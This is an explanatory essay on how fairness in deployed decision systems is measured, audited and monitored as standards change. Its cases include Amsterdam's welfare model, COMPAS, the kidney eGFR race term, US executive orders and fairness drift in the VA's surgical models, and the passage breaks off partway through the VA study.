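# Monitoring and Redesigning Deployed AI Systems as Standards of Bias Change, with Lessons from Computer Security

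## What are a fairness standard, an audit and a monitor?

Welfare offices, hospitals, tax authorities and employers use software to help decide whom to investigate, treat, audit or interview. Much of this software uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new people. Such a system can treat some groups worse than others, and a developer may test for this before release. The system then stays in use, often for years. Meanwhile, the mix of people it assesses may change, its makers may update it, and a court, a regulator or the public may change their view of what is unfair. Monitoring means measuring the system while it runs. Redesign means changing or withdrawing it in response to a measurement or a new rule.

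ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, define bias as systematically different treatment of people, groups or objects. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that some bias in this sense is necessary, since a program that sorts cases has to treat them differently. Whether a difference is unfair is a separate judgement, and they found no universal definition of fairness in the standards or the research. The EU's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. Anyone who wants to test a system therefore has to decide which differences to count as unfair.

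### Four outcomes and what to count

Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The model computed a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, none of them explicitly gender or racial background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. This did not mean rejection, but the investigator could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's results from the city, broken down by group, and published them.

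Every application falls into one of four categories. An application that the model flags is a true positive if it needed investigating and a false positive if it didn't. An unflagged application is a false negative if it needed investigating and a true negative if it didn't. Sorting applications this way requires a ground truth, the actual outcome to compare with the prediction. Amsterdam used its own staff's judgment of whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

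A fairness metric is a number computed for each group from a system's decisions. The difference between two groups' numbers is the fairness gap. These are four such metrics for the city's original model, where TP, FP and TN stand for the counts of true positives, false positives and true negatives:

| Metric | Calculation | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
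| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both measure wrong flags. The false positive rate is the share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flags anyway, while the false discovery rate is the share of flagged applicants who were flagged by mistake. In Amsterdam, the false positive rate was 18 percentage points higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, but the false discovery rate was six points higher for Dutch applicants. Someone could therefore cite the first rate to argue that the model was biased against foreigners, or the second to argue the reverse.

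The city chose the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that groups should bear that burden evenly. It decided against the false discovery rate because it saw that rate as a measure of the model's efficiency more than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

Another metric, calibration, applies to the scores themselves. As Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, about 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 should turn out to be true cases, and likewise for other scores. A calibrated score therefore means the same thing for everybody, but flags made by applying a cut-off to it can still be more reliable for one group than for another, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If the flagged members of one group mostly score 0.6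 and those of another mostly 0.9, about 60% of flags will be right in the first group and about 90% in the second, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated in both.

### Why the metrics conflict

The disagreement between Amsterdam's metrics has a mathematical cause. Write p for the share of true cases in a group (its base rate), PPV for the share of flags that are right, and TPR for the share of true cases that the system flags. PPV is one minus the false discovery rate. Chouldechova showed that these three numbers fix the false positive rate, FPR:

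FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

The derivation starts with a group of 1,000 people, of whom 1,000 × p are true cases. The system correctly flags a share TPR of these, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate.

Two groups of 1,000 people can both have a PPV and TPR of 0.8 but different false positive rates. If p is 0.5 in the first group, there are 500 true cases and the system flags 400 of them. Since 80% of flags are correct, it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people who are not true cases, a false positive rate of 20%. If p is 0.2 in the second group, the system flags 160 of the 200 true cases and 40 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 5%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in either group, but a person who is not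 a true case is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

Suppose the operator insists on a 5% false positive rate in both groups and on equally reliable flags. The group with p = 0.5 can then have only 25 wrong flags and therefore only 100 right ones, so the system finds 100 of its 500 true cases. In the other group it still finds 160 of 200. The system therefore misses 80% of true cases in the group with p = 0.5 and 20% in the other.

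This arithmetic explains the field's best-known dispute, which concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova reanalyzed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found support for both claims. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones, equally reliable labels necessarily had unequal error rates.

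Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who have the predicted outcome should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

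None of this shows which metric is right. It also assumes that the measured base rate, p, is accurate, but bias can cause part of the difference in measured base rates between groups. COMPAS's ground truth is based on arrests, which depend partly on where the police look for crime. Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, in which staff may have judged foreigners more harshly.

### What a fairness standard contains

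A fairness standard is the rule in force for what counts as bias. It specifies a metric, the groups to compare and the size of gap to tolerate. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats the COMPAS dispute as a case of missing specification, in which two competent analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same dataset because they have no agreed standard. A familiar standard is the four-fifths rule, from American guidelines of 1978 on hiring. Its metric is the selection rate, and the rule treats a group's rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact.

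An audit's result can depend on how the auditor divides people into groups. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a statistically significant difference. But among candidates matched to mid-salary jobs, 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men reached a shortlist, a ratio of 0.786, just under four-fifths.

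The tolerance matters as much, and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency provides a rare example of one that an agency wrote for itself. The agency used a model to select parents for investigation from among those who had claimed benefit for days at home with a sick child. After criticism from its supervisory body, it designed a fairness procedure with two tests. The first compares a group's share of a random sample with its share of the people the model picks. The model fails if the share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points between the two. The second test is used only if the model fails the first, and checks whether the group's share of all picks differs from its share of correct picks by more than 10 points.

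Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* applied this procedure to records from 2017. Only people with higher education failed the first test, and they passed the second, so the agency would have had no cause to adjust the model. Yet in the same records, among people who had made no mistake, women were more than 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as men, and people of foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as people of Swedish background. The agency replied that being selected for investigation is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. That is hard to accept, because the investigation is itself a burden. Computer Weekly later reported that the model had been suspended after the Swedish data protection authority intervened.

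### One date or many

A one-off audit is a bias test made at one date on one version of a system. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual routine as choosing a metric, computing it on a test set and comparing the result with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. Post-deployment monitoring repeats the measurement, or runs it continuously, after the system enters real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term for any kind of measurement from the moment a system is in even partial operation, so both a yearly recalculation and an alarm that runs on every day's decisions would count. The report also describes the field's methods and vocabulary as still at an early stage.

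An audit's result can depend on the year it is done. In Barcelona, men's shortlisting rate exceeded women's by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and by less than 1.3 in 2022, with no retraining or deliberate intervention on record. The trend is also hard to interpret, because the overall shortlisting rate fell from roughly 18% to 9% over the same period. If the rates for men and women had both halved, the gap would have halved too, to a little over three points, while the ratio between the rates stayed the same. The gap narrowed by more than that, but Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether this reflected fairer treatment or a tighter market.

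Some standards are easier to monitor than others. As the Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter *Fairness* explains, measuring a selection rate requires only the system's decisions and each person's group. Measuring error rates also requires ground truth, which may arrive late or never. False negatives are especially hard to count because nobody investigates the people the system passed over.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into the scheme. They don't make a single yes-or-no decision, they can answer the same question differently each time, and people use them in ways that testers didn't foresee. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore treats testing before and after release as one continuous process. Evidence after release includes users' reports of harmful answers and public databases of incidents, both of which are limited to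 what people notice and choose to report.

### Why a passed audit can cease to hold

A system that passed its audit may fail a later one because the standard, the conditions or the system itself changed. The two groups from the worked example, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, illustrate how these causes differ.

Under a standard that compares false discovery rates, the system passes because 20% of flags are wrong in each group. If a regulator switches to comparing false positive rates, which are 20% in one group and 5% in the other, and tolerates a gap of five points, the system fails even though its decisions haven't changed. The regulator's switch is a standard change. Tightening the tolerance or protecting a new group could also make an unchanged system fail.

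A gap can also open when the original standard and the software stay the same but the caseload changes. If true cases become rarer in the group with p = 0.2 and p falls to 0.1, a system that still flags 80% of true cases and 5% of everyone else will flag 80 people rightly and 45 wrongly out of every 1,000 in that group. The group's false discovery rate rises from 20% to 36%, which opens a gap of 16 percentage points where the audit found none. A gap that changes over time under an unchanged standard is called fairness drift. Changes to the system can also cause it, for instance when engineers retrain the model, an operator moves the cut-off or a supplier ships an update.

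An auditor can in principle tell these causes apart. Applying the new standard to the old results shows the effect of changing the standard, and running the old and new versions of the software on the same people shows the effect of changing the system. Both checks require good records and access. In Barcelona, the platform's matching logic was a trade secret and nobody had recorded the staff's search terms, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the applicants, the platform and the staff.

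Work on these problems comes from three fields. Engineers who maintain predictive models have long known that performance decays after release, but they were slow to start checking fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that a 2017 checklist of 28 tests for production systems, by Breck and colleagues, includes seven monitoring tests, none of them for fairness. Computer security researchers assume that no one can prevent every flaw, and *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) applies their practices of mitigation, detection and response to biased systems. Ethicists of design add that the values a system should reflect can change. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) says that designers tend to treat values as settled once they have written them into a product, and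 proposes that they track those values, and redesign where necessary, for as long as the product is in use.

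## Why do fairness standards change?

A fairness standard expresses values, such as equal treatment or freedom from needless investigation, so it can change when people's values do. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel classified such changes in *Design for value change* (2018) and listed technical features that help a product accommodate them. Van der Weij and colleagues, including van de Poel, distinguish five kinds of value change.

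### Five kinds of value change

A new value can emerge, as sustainability did in the design of energy systems. An existing value can become relevant to a technology, as health did for wind turbines after researchers found that their noise could harm people living nearby. Priorities can shift, as they did when car designers, who once concentrated on the people inside the car, began to give more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. A value can also take on a new meaning. People used to associate privacy with having a room of their own, and now mostly associate it with control over data. Finally, a value's specification, the concrete requirements that put it into practice, can change, as it did for animal welfare when the EU outlawed battery cages.

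Each kind has a counterpart in bias:

| Kind of change | Example in bias | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| New value | People come to expect reasons for a machine's decision, and auditors start checking whether every group gets a usable explanation | Adds a metric |
| New relevance | Doctors come to see racial equality as an issue for a laboratory equation | Creates a metric, groups and a tolerance where there were none |
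| New priority | A tax authority comes to worry more about false accusations than about missed fraud | The metric or the tolerance |
| New meaning | Equality in hiring comes to mean equal chances for capable candidates, where it used to mean equal selection rates | The metric |
| New specification | A regulator raises the four-fifths threshold to nine-tenths, or adds disabled people to the groups employers must compare | The tolerance or the groups |

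The kinds overlap. Van der Weij and colleagues treat the change in car design as a shift of priority but add that it could also count as a new specification of safety. This overlap is not a problem for an auditor, who can use the right-hand column to determine what to recalculate.

The wind turbine example is more problematic because people valued health long before anyone built a turbine, and the new information was about noise. Calling this a value change confuses new evidence with a new standard, and an auditor should keep the two apart. Suppose a hospital tolerates a gap of five percentage points between men's and women's false negative rates, and a better study finds that the gap was 12 points all along. The hospital has discovered a failure under its existing standard. If the gap is four points and the hospital cuts its tolerance to three, the standard has changed. An auditor can tell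 which has happened by applying the old standard to the new evidence. If the system fails, it was already unfair by the operator's own rule.

In *Understanding technology-induced value change* (2022), van de Poel summarizes an explanation of why values change that he and Olya Kudina took from the philosopher John Dewey. On this account, values are tools that people carry over from past experience to deal with moral problems. When a situation feels wrong and the existing values don't capture why, people inquire into it and may revise a value. The revision can be limited to that situation. For example, people found Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, intrusive at dinner even when it wasn't recording, but the general idea of privacy stayed the same. A revision can also spread more widely. Around 2014, individual complaints about embarrassing material that stayed online grew into court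 cases against Google and a general "right to be forgotten". Sometimes no earlier value fits, so people articulate a new one, as they did with explainability when machine learning turned out to be opaque.

### The race term in the kidney equation

In American kidney medicine, local revisions came before a general one. Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Because GFR is hard to measure directly, laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The estimate, eGFR, affects who sees a specialist and who gets a transplant. A patient not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls to 20.

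The first widely used equation dates from 1999 and raised the result by 21% for every Black patient. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace this to a claim that Black people have more muscle on average, which they call a misconception without evidence. An equation of 2009 reduced the increase to 16%. For a man with a creatinine level, C, above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement are:

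2009: eGFR = 141 × (C / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: eGFR = 142 × (C / 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5, the 2009 equation gives 21.4 if he is Black and 18.4 if he isn't, so he qualifies for waiting time only if he isn't Black. The 2021 equation gives 19.8 regardless of race, so he qualifies either way.

Some hospitals had already dropped the race term on their own. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force to settle the matter nationally. Its co-chair, Cynthia Delgado, said in Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021) that the biggest concern was whether the term had affected decisions to refer patients for transplants. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the task force compared 26 approaches over ten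 months and heard testimony from patients and clinicians. Its report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, recommended that every laboratory use the equation without race, because the calculation leaves race out, its developers had used diverse data, its possible harms don't fall disproportionately on one group, and laboratories could adopt it at once.

The new equation was not simply more accurate. Its developers tested several versions on 4,050 people whose GFR they knew from direct measurement, and found these median errors, in milliliters per minute for a standard body size:

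| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race, with cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

By this metric, the recommended creatinine equation (the third row) has more than twice the fairness gap of the one it replaced. But the new equation has the smaller gap when measured by the share of estimates within 30% of the true value. That share was 85.1% for Black participants and 89.5% for others with the 2009 equation, and 87.2% and 86.5% with the 2021 equation. The direction of the error also matters because the old equation made Black patients look healthier than they were, while the new one makes them look sicker.

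So the change came partly from new evidence and partly from a new standard. The old equation's error of 3.7, which had not appeared in the data its developers first used, was a problem for anyone who wanted accurate estimates for everybody. But accuracy alone is unlikely to have led the task force to the 2021 creatinine equation. Its choice also depended on a rule that race, as a social category, should not be in the formula. That rule restricts the inputs and is not a fairness metric. Critics could point to work by Hsu and colleagues, cited in the systematic review *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, in which removing race from creatinine equations increased bias and reduced accuracy. Both sides saw promise in cystatin C, a second blood marker whose relation to GFR doesn't seem to depend on race, and the task force called for wider use of it.

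The developers of the new equation estimated that it would add about 620,000 Black adults to the count of Americans with chronic kidney disease and remove more than three million other adults. A lower estimate of kidney function can bring earlier treatment, but it can also rule out drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. A higher estimate can delay treatment and allow those drugs. The effect of the switch also depends on the country. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* applied the old and new equations to 21,617 residents of Amsterdam and found that the switch modestly raised the number of diagnoses among people of African ancestry but barely changed the overall classification.

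The largest documented benefit came from a separate correction to patients' waiting times. In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, barred race-based equations from transplant decisions. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes a further rule, in force since January 5, 2023, that requires hospitals to search their waiting lists for these patients and backdate their waiting time. More than 21,000 candidates gained time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a median gain of 1.7 years; the average wait is three to five years. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports an associated increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings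 among Black candidates. That figure comes from comparing rates before and after the rule, so other changes in the same years could account for some of it.

The correction missed many people. At a large transplant center in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 274 Black patients were candidates for extra time and 109 received it. Another 104 had no laboratory record old enough to prove their case, and nine had died. *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* argues that researchers focus on ideally fair end states and neglect the path a system takes toward them. The Chicago figures support this, because patients with the same claim under the new standard had different outcomes depending on whether somebody had kept their blood results.

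Doctors outside kidney care also reconsidered. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are giving up tools that take a patient's race into account.

### Fifty years of fair tests

In the kidney case, new data and new values emerged at the same time. Educational and employment testing is a clearer example of a shift in values, because psychologists kept changing the definition of a fair test while looking at the same kind of data.

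In 1968 the American psychologist Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if its predictions for some group were consistently too high or too low. She compared admission test scores with the grades of black and white students at three colleges and found little bias. Where she did find some, the test had predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could satisfy Cleary's definition and still shut out capable people. Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers would succeed at a college, so the test is fair by Cleary's definition. The college admits only high scorers. In group A, 800 of 1,000 applicants score high, but in group B only 200 of 1,000 do. In group A, 620 applicants would succeed (560 high scorers and 60 low scorers), and the college admits 800. In group B, 380 would succeed (140 high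 scorers and 240 low scorers), and it admits 200. Thorndike wanted the ratio of applicants admitted to applicants who would succeed to be the same in every group. Here it is 1.29 in group A and 0.53 in group B.

In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed another definition: applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of admission in every group. In the example, that chance is 560 out of 620, or 90%, in group A and 140 out of 380, or 37%, in group B. This chance is called the true positive rate. Computer scientists reintroduced Cole's condition in 2016 under the name "equal opportunity".

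Richard Darlington had already pointed out in 1971 that the leading definitions contradict one another in most realistic cases. He proposed that institutions state openly how much predicted performance they would give up to admit more members of a minority. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added that a definition like Cole's has a counterpart, which requires equal chances of rejection across groups for those who would fail, and that satisfying one usually means violating the other. They concluded that the institution had to state how harmful it considered each kind of mistake. Interest in the subject faded soon afterwards, and machine learning researchers ran into the same conflicts four decades later.

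Under van der Weij and colleagues' classification, these were changes in meaning. Cleary understood fairness as accurate prediction, and Cole as a fair chance for capable people. Each new meaning changed the metric but not the groups.

Legislation can change what counts as fair. During the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, converted scores on its aptitude test into rankings within each racial group, so a black candidate and a white candidate with the same rank in their own groups received the same score. Congress banned such adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and a practice that officials had adopted for the sake of fairness became unlawful discrimination, even though the test had not changed.

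### The American federal shift of 2025

The 1991 act also wrote disparate impact into employment law. Under this doctrine, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group significantly more than others and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. No one has to prove intent to discriminate. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces the idea to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The doctrine matters for software because a program has no intentions, and a gap between groups is often the only evidence of a problem.

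On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025), the order's rationale is that such liability pushes businesses to consider race and balance their numbers to avoid lawsuits. Trump told agencies to give enforcement low priority. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says he also told the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* adds that he ordered a review of whether federal authority overrides state disparate-impact laws.

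The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. But a president can't repeal a statute by order, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact under the 1991 act. An employer whose screening software selects women at 78% of the rate for men therefore faces less risk of federal enforcement, but the same law still applies if a worker sues. Trump didn't replace the existing metric, but he reduced the consequences of failing it, which for many employers has much the same effect as allowing a larger disparity.

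The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), signed on July 23, concerns the large language models that the government buys. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a destructive ideology that distorts AI output, and gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures it generated. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarizes the order's two requirements as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers. The order applies only to government purchases, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models on the private market. The White House budget office issued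 its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to revise their purchasing procedures.

This order shifts the focus of bias from race and gender to political viewpoints. Auditors looking for racial or gender bias might check whether a chatbot portrays doctors as men. Under the new order, an instruction that a developer added to make pictures more diverse can itself count as bias. The order sets no metric or tolerance, and political slant is hard to measure.

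The 2025 executive order on disparate impact is good evidence of the rule in force, but poor evidence that the American public's values changed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* rejects the order as a misunderstanding of the law, and describes how it pushes agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift settlements already won. The wider campaign against diversity programs has also met resistance, and KFF's *Elimination of Federal Diversity Initiatives* notes that courts have halted or modified some of it.

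Even standards that one considers moral progress can be imposed by people with power. Judges established disparate impact in 1971, and OPTN's board imposed the kidney rule on every transplant hospital in the country. It is better to distinguish standards by how they came about than by whether one likes them. The kidney task force compared alternatives on stated criteria and took testimony, and published error figures let critics see what the task force gave up in its choice. Executive Order 14319 also offers reasons, but it provides no measure for checking whether a model has become more neutral.

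### Can anyone comply with a moving standard?

Operators can fairly complain that passing an audit seems to prove little if the standard can reverse within a year. For example, an American employer who narrowed a hiring gap in 2024 to avoid a disparate-impact suit may have learned in 2025 that the government regards such efforts as racial balancing.

Putting a date on the standard answers much of the complaint. A building has to meet the code in force when the builder got the permit, and a later code may require new work without making the old certificate false. Likewise, a pass under the 2024 standard remains correct even if the system fails the 2026 standard.

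Harder cases arise when people suffered under the old standard. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on a proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing, a nonprofit in the transplant system. The plaintiffs claim that it prolonged Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the race adjustment, and the network replies that its policy was "silent" on how to calculate the scores. It seems right to judge blame in such disputes by the rules and knowledge of the time. But harm can be repaired without assigning blame, as OPTN did when it gave patients their waiting time back. When the benefit is scarce, repair also burdens others, because moving one candidate up a waiting list moves another down.

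Recording a date does not prevent an operator from rewriting its standard in order to pass. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency was in a position to do this because it designed the two tests that its own fraud model had to meet. An operator that sets its own tests should at least publish its reasons for changing them and report results under both the old and new standards for a while, so that outsiders can tell whether the system or the standard changed.

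Some people would deny that values change. In their view, the principles of justice stay fixed, and people only get better or worse at applying them. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), for example, the US Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination under a 1964 law. The majority said it was applying the words Congress had written, although hardly anyone in 1964 had read them that way. This view also explains why the people who removed the race term tried to undo its effects by giving back years of waiting time. They thought the old practice had been wrong even when it was in use, not just that tastes had changed.

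A fixed principle can settle very little. Cleary and Cole both wanted equal treatment for applicants, and the 2025 order against disparate-impact liability is titled "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The philosophical dispute doesn't change the work of someone running a monitor, because a new application of an old principle still requires a new metric, new groups or a new tolerance. But it matters to people the system treated badly in the past, who have a stronger claim to repair if the practice was wrong all along.

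### Should a system follow opinion by itself?

If fairness standards keep changing, engineers could try to build systems that adapt to them. In *Dynamic Fairness*, Stillwell (2026) criticizes existing methods for treating justice as a fixed optimization problem and calls for systems capable of "continuous moral learning". The proposed framework combines causal reasoning, adaptive mechanisms and what Stillwell calls counterfactual governance. Stillwell supports it with conceptual analysis, a formal statement of the problem and examples using synthetic data, and acknowledges significant risks. The criticism of existing methods is sound, but the framework has not yet been tested on real cases, and there are reasons to doubt it.

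People's answers to moral questions can change even when their moral reasoning hasn't. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people in repeated sessions to choose between hypothetical kidney patients, and found that participants sometimes gave a different answer to the same question. Simple models trained on the answers became less accurate over time. The researchers argue that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in moral reasoning and ignore those that come from inattention or cognitive bias. But deciding which changes are legitimate is itself a moral judgment, and a system that learns only from the answers has no independent basis for making it.

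Public opinion can also be stable and unjust. Many fairness standards exist to protect minorities from treatment that a majority would otherwise accept. If a welfare model's fairness standard followed public opinion, a year of hostile news coverage might widen the gap it allowed between foreigners and others, when foreigners most needed the earlier, stricter limit.

Automated systems can also influence the standards used to judge them. *Bias in the Machine?*, which argues for ongoing ethical scrutiny instead of a single audit, quotes Kudina and van de Poel's observation that values are partly a product of how people use technology. People who live with an automated system for years may come to regard its decisions as normal. If the system then adjusts itself to their views, it is partly learning from its own past behavior.

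For monitoring, the main objection to letting software adjust its own fairness standard as opinion changes is that this can hide fairness drift. An auditor detects drift by measuring the gap against a fixed standard. If the software's tolerance grows along with the gap, the system can pass every monthly audit. Logging each adjustment would help, but somebody would still have to decide whether the adjustment was acceptable, so the system would no longer be following opinion by itself.

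Software can still help by gathering evidence of changing views. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in written sources over time, along with large surveys such as the World Values Survey. People who have to explain their decision can then decide whether to change the standard. OPTN made the latest revision to its waiting-time rule this way, as its *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) records. The public could comment from January 21 to March 19, 2025, the board approved the change in June, and it took effect on September 10. That is slow for a software change, but every hospital knew which rule applied on which day.

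## Can a system become unfair when nobody changes it?

Fairness drift can occur even if the code and the cut-off stay the same, because a fairness metric depends on the people the system assesses as well as the software. One group's circumstances may change faster than another's, the system may start to assess a different mix of people, or its own decisions may change the people it assesses next. Drift can also narrow a gap between groups, so an out-of-date audit can make a system look better or worse than it is.

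### When groups change at different rates

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the example of a hospital that trained a disease model on data from 2019. By 2023 the disease has become much more common in one group but not in another. They assume that sick and healthy patients in each group look the same in the data as they did before. The model therefore still flags the same share of sick patients (TPR) and the same share of healthy ones (FPR). But the share of the whole group that it flags also depends on p, the share who are sick:

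selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose a model flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in each of two groups, and 10% of each group is sick. The model flags 17% of each group, and 47% of those flags are correct. If the disease then spreads to 30% of one group, the model flags 31% of that group, and 77% of those flags are correct. The groups now differ by 14 percentage points in selection rate and by 30 points in the share of flags that are correct, even though the true and false positive rates are still the same in both groups.

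Whether the model now fails depends on the fairness standard. A hospital that requires equal error rates can expect the results of its old audit to hold, but one that requires equal selection rates or equally reliable flags can't expect this. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model can have equal selection rates both before and after such a shift only if it can't tell sick people from healthy ones at all, or if the changes in the two groups balance. In the example, the disease would have to become more common by the same number of percentage points in both groups. Amsterdam's preferred metric, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flags, equals (1 − p) × FPR, so it also changes when p does.

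The assumption behind this result may not hold. If doctors start testing one group earlier, its recorded cases will be milder. The model may then catch fewer of them, which would make the error rates drift as well. Asiaee and Aryan tested their mathematics only on synthetic and partly synthetic data, so we can't tell from their tests how often the assumption holds in real hospitals.

### When the mix of people changes

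A gap between two groups' error rates can open when the mix of people within one group changes. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients under 60 and 20% of healthy patients over 60, whatever their sex. If half of the healthy men and half of the healthy women are over 60, the false positive rate is 12.5% for both. If the share over 60 rises to 80% among the healthy women, their rate rises to 17%, even though the model treats any given patient as before. A change in a group's size alone doesn't open a gap. If women go from 8% to 12% of a hospital's patients but are otherwise similar to the women it saw before, the model's error rates for women and for men stay the same.

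A model can perform much worse when it is applied to a new population. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. During the first year, staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader set of patients, and the number rose to 136. Among the original kind of patient, it was still 22. The paper doesn't break these figures down by race or sex, so they don't show whether a fairness gap opened. But if most of the new patients had come from one group, that group's false discovery rate would have risen far more than the others'.

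### Ten years of surgical records

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift in 1,739,666 surgical cases at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They built three models, based on a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They trained the models on cases from 2013, without race as an input, and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing women with men and Black patients with white ones.

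The researchers left one copy of each model unchanged and monitored a second with an automatic drift detector. When the second copy's predicted risks differed too much from patients' actual outcomes, they recalibrated it by adjusting those risks to match recent outcomes. Both the detector and the recalibration used data from all patients together, as is current practice. Over the ten years, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

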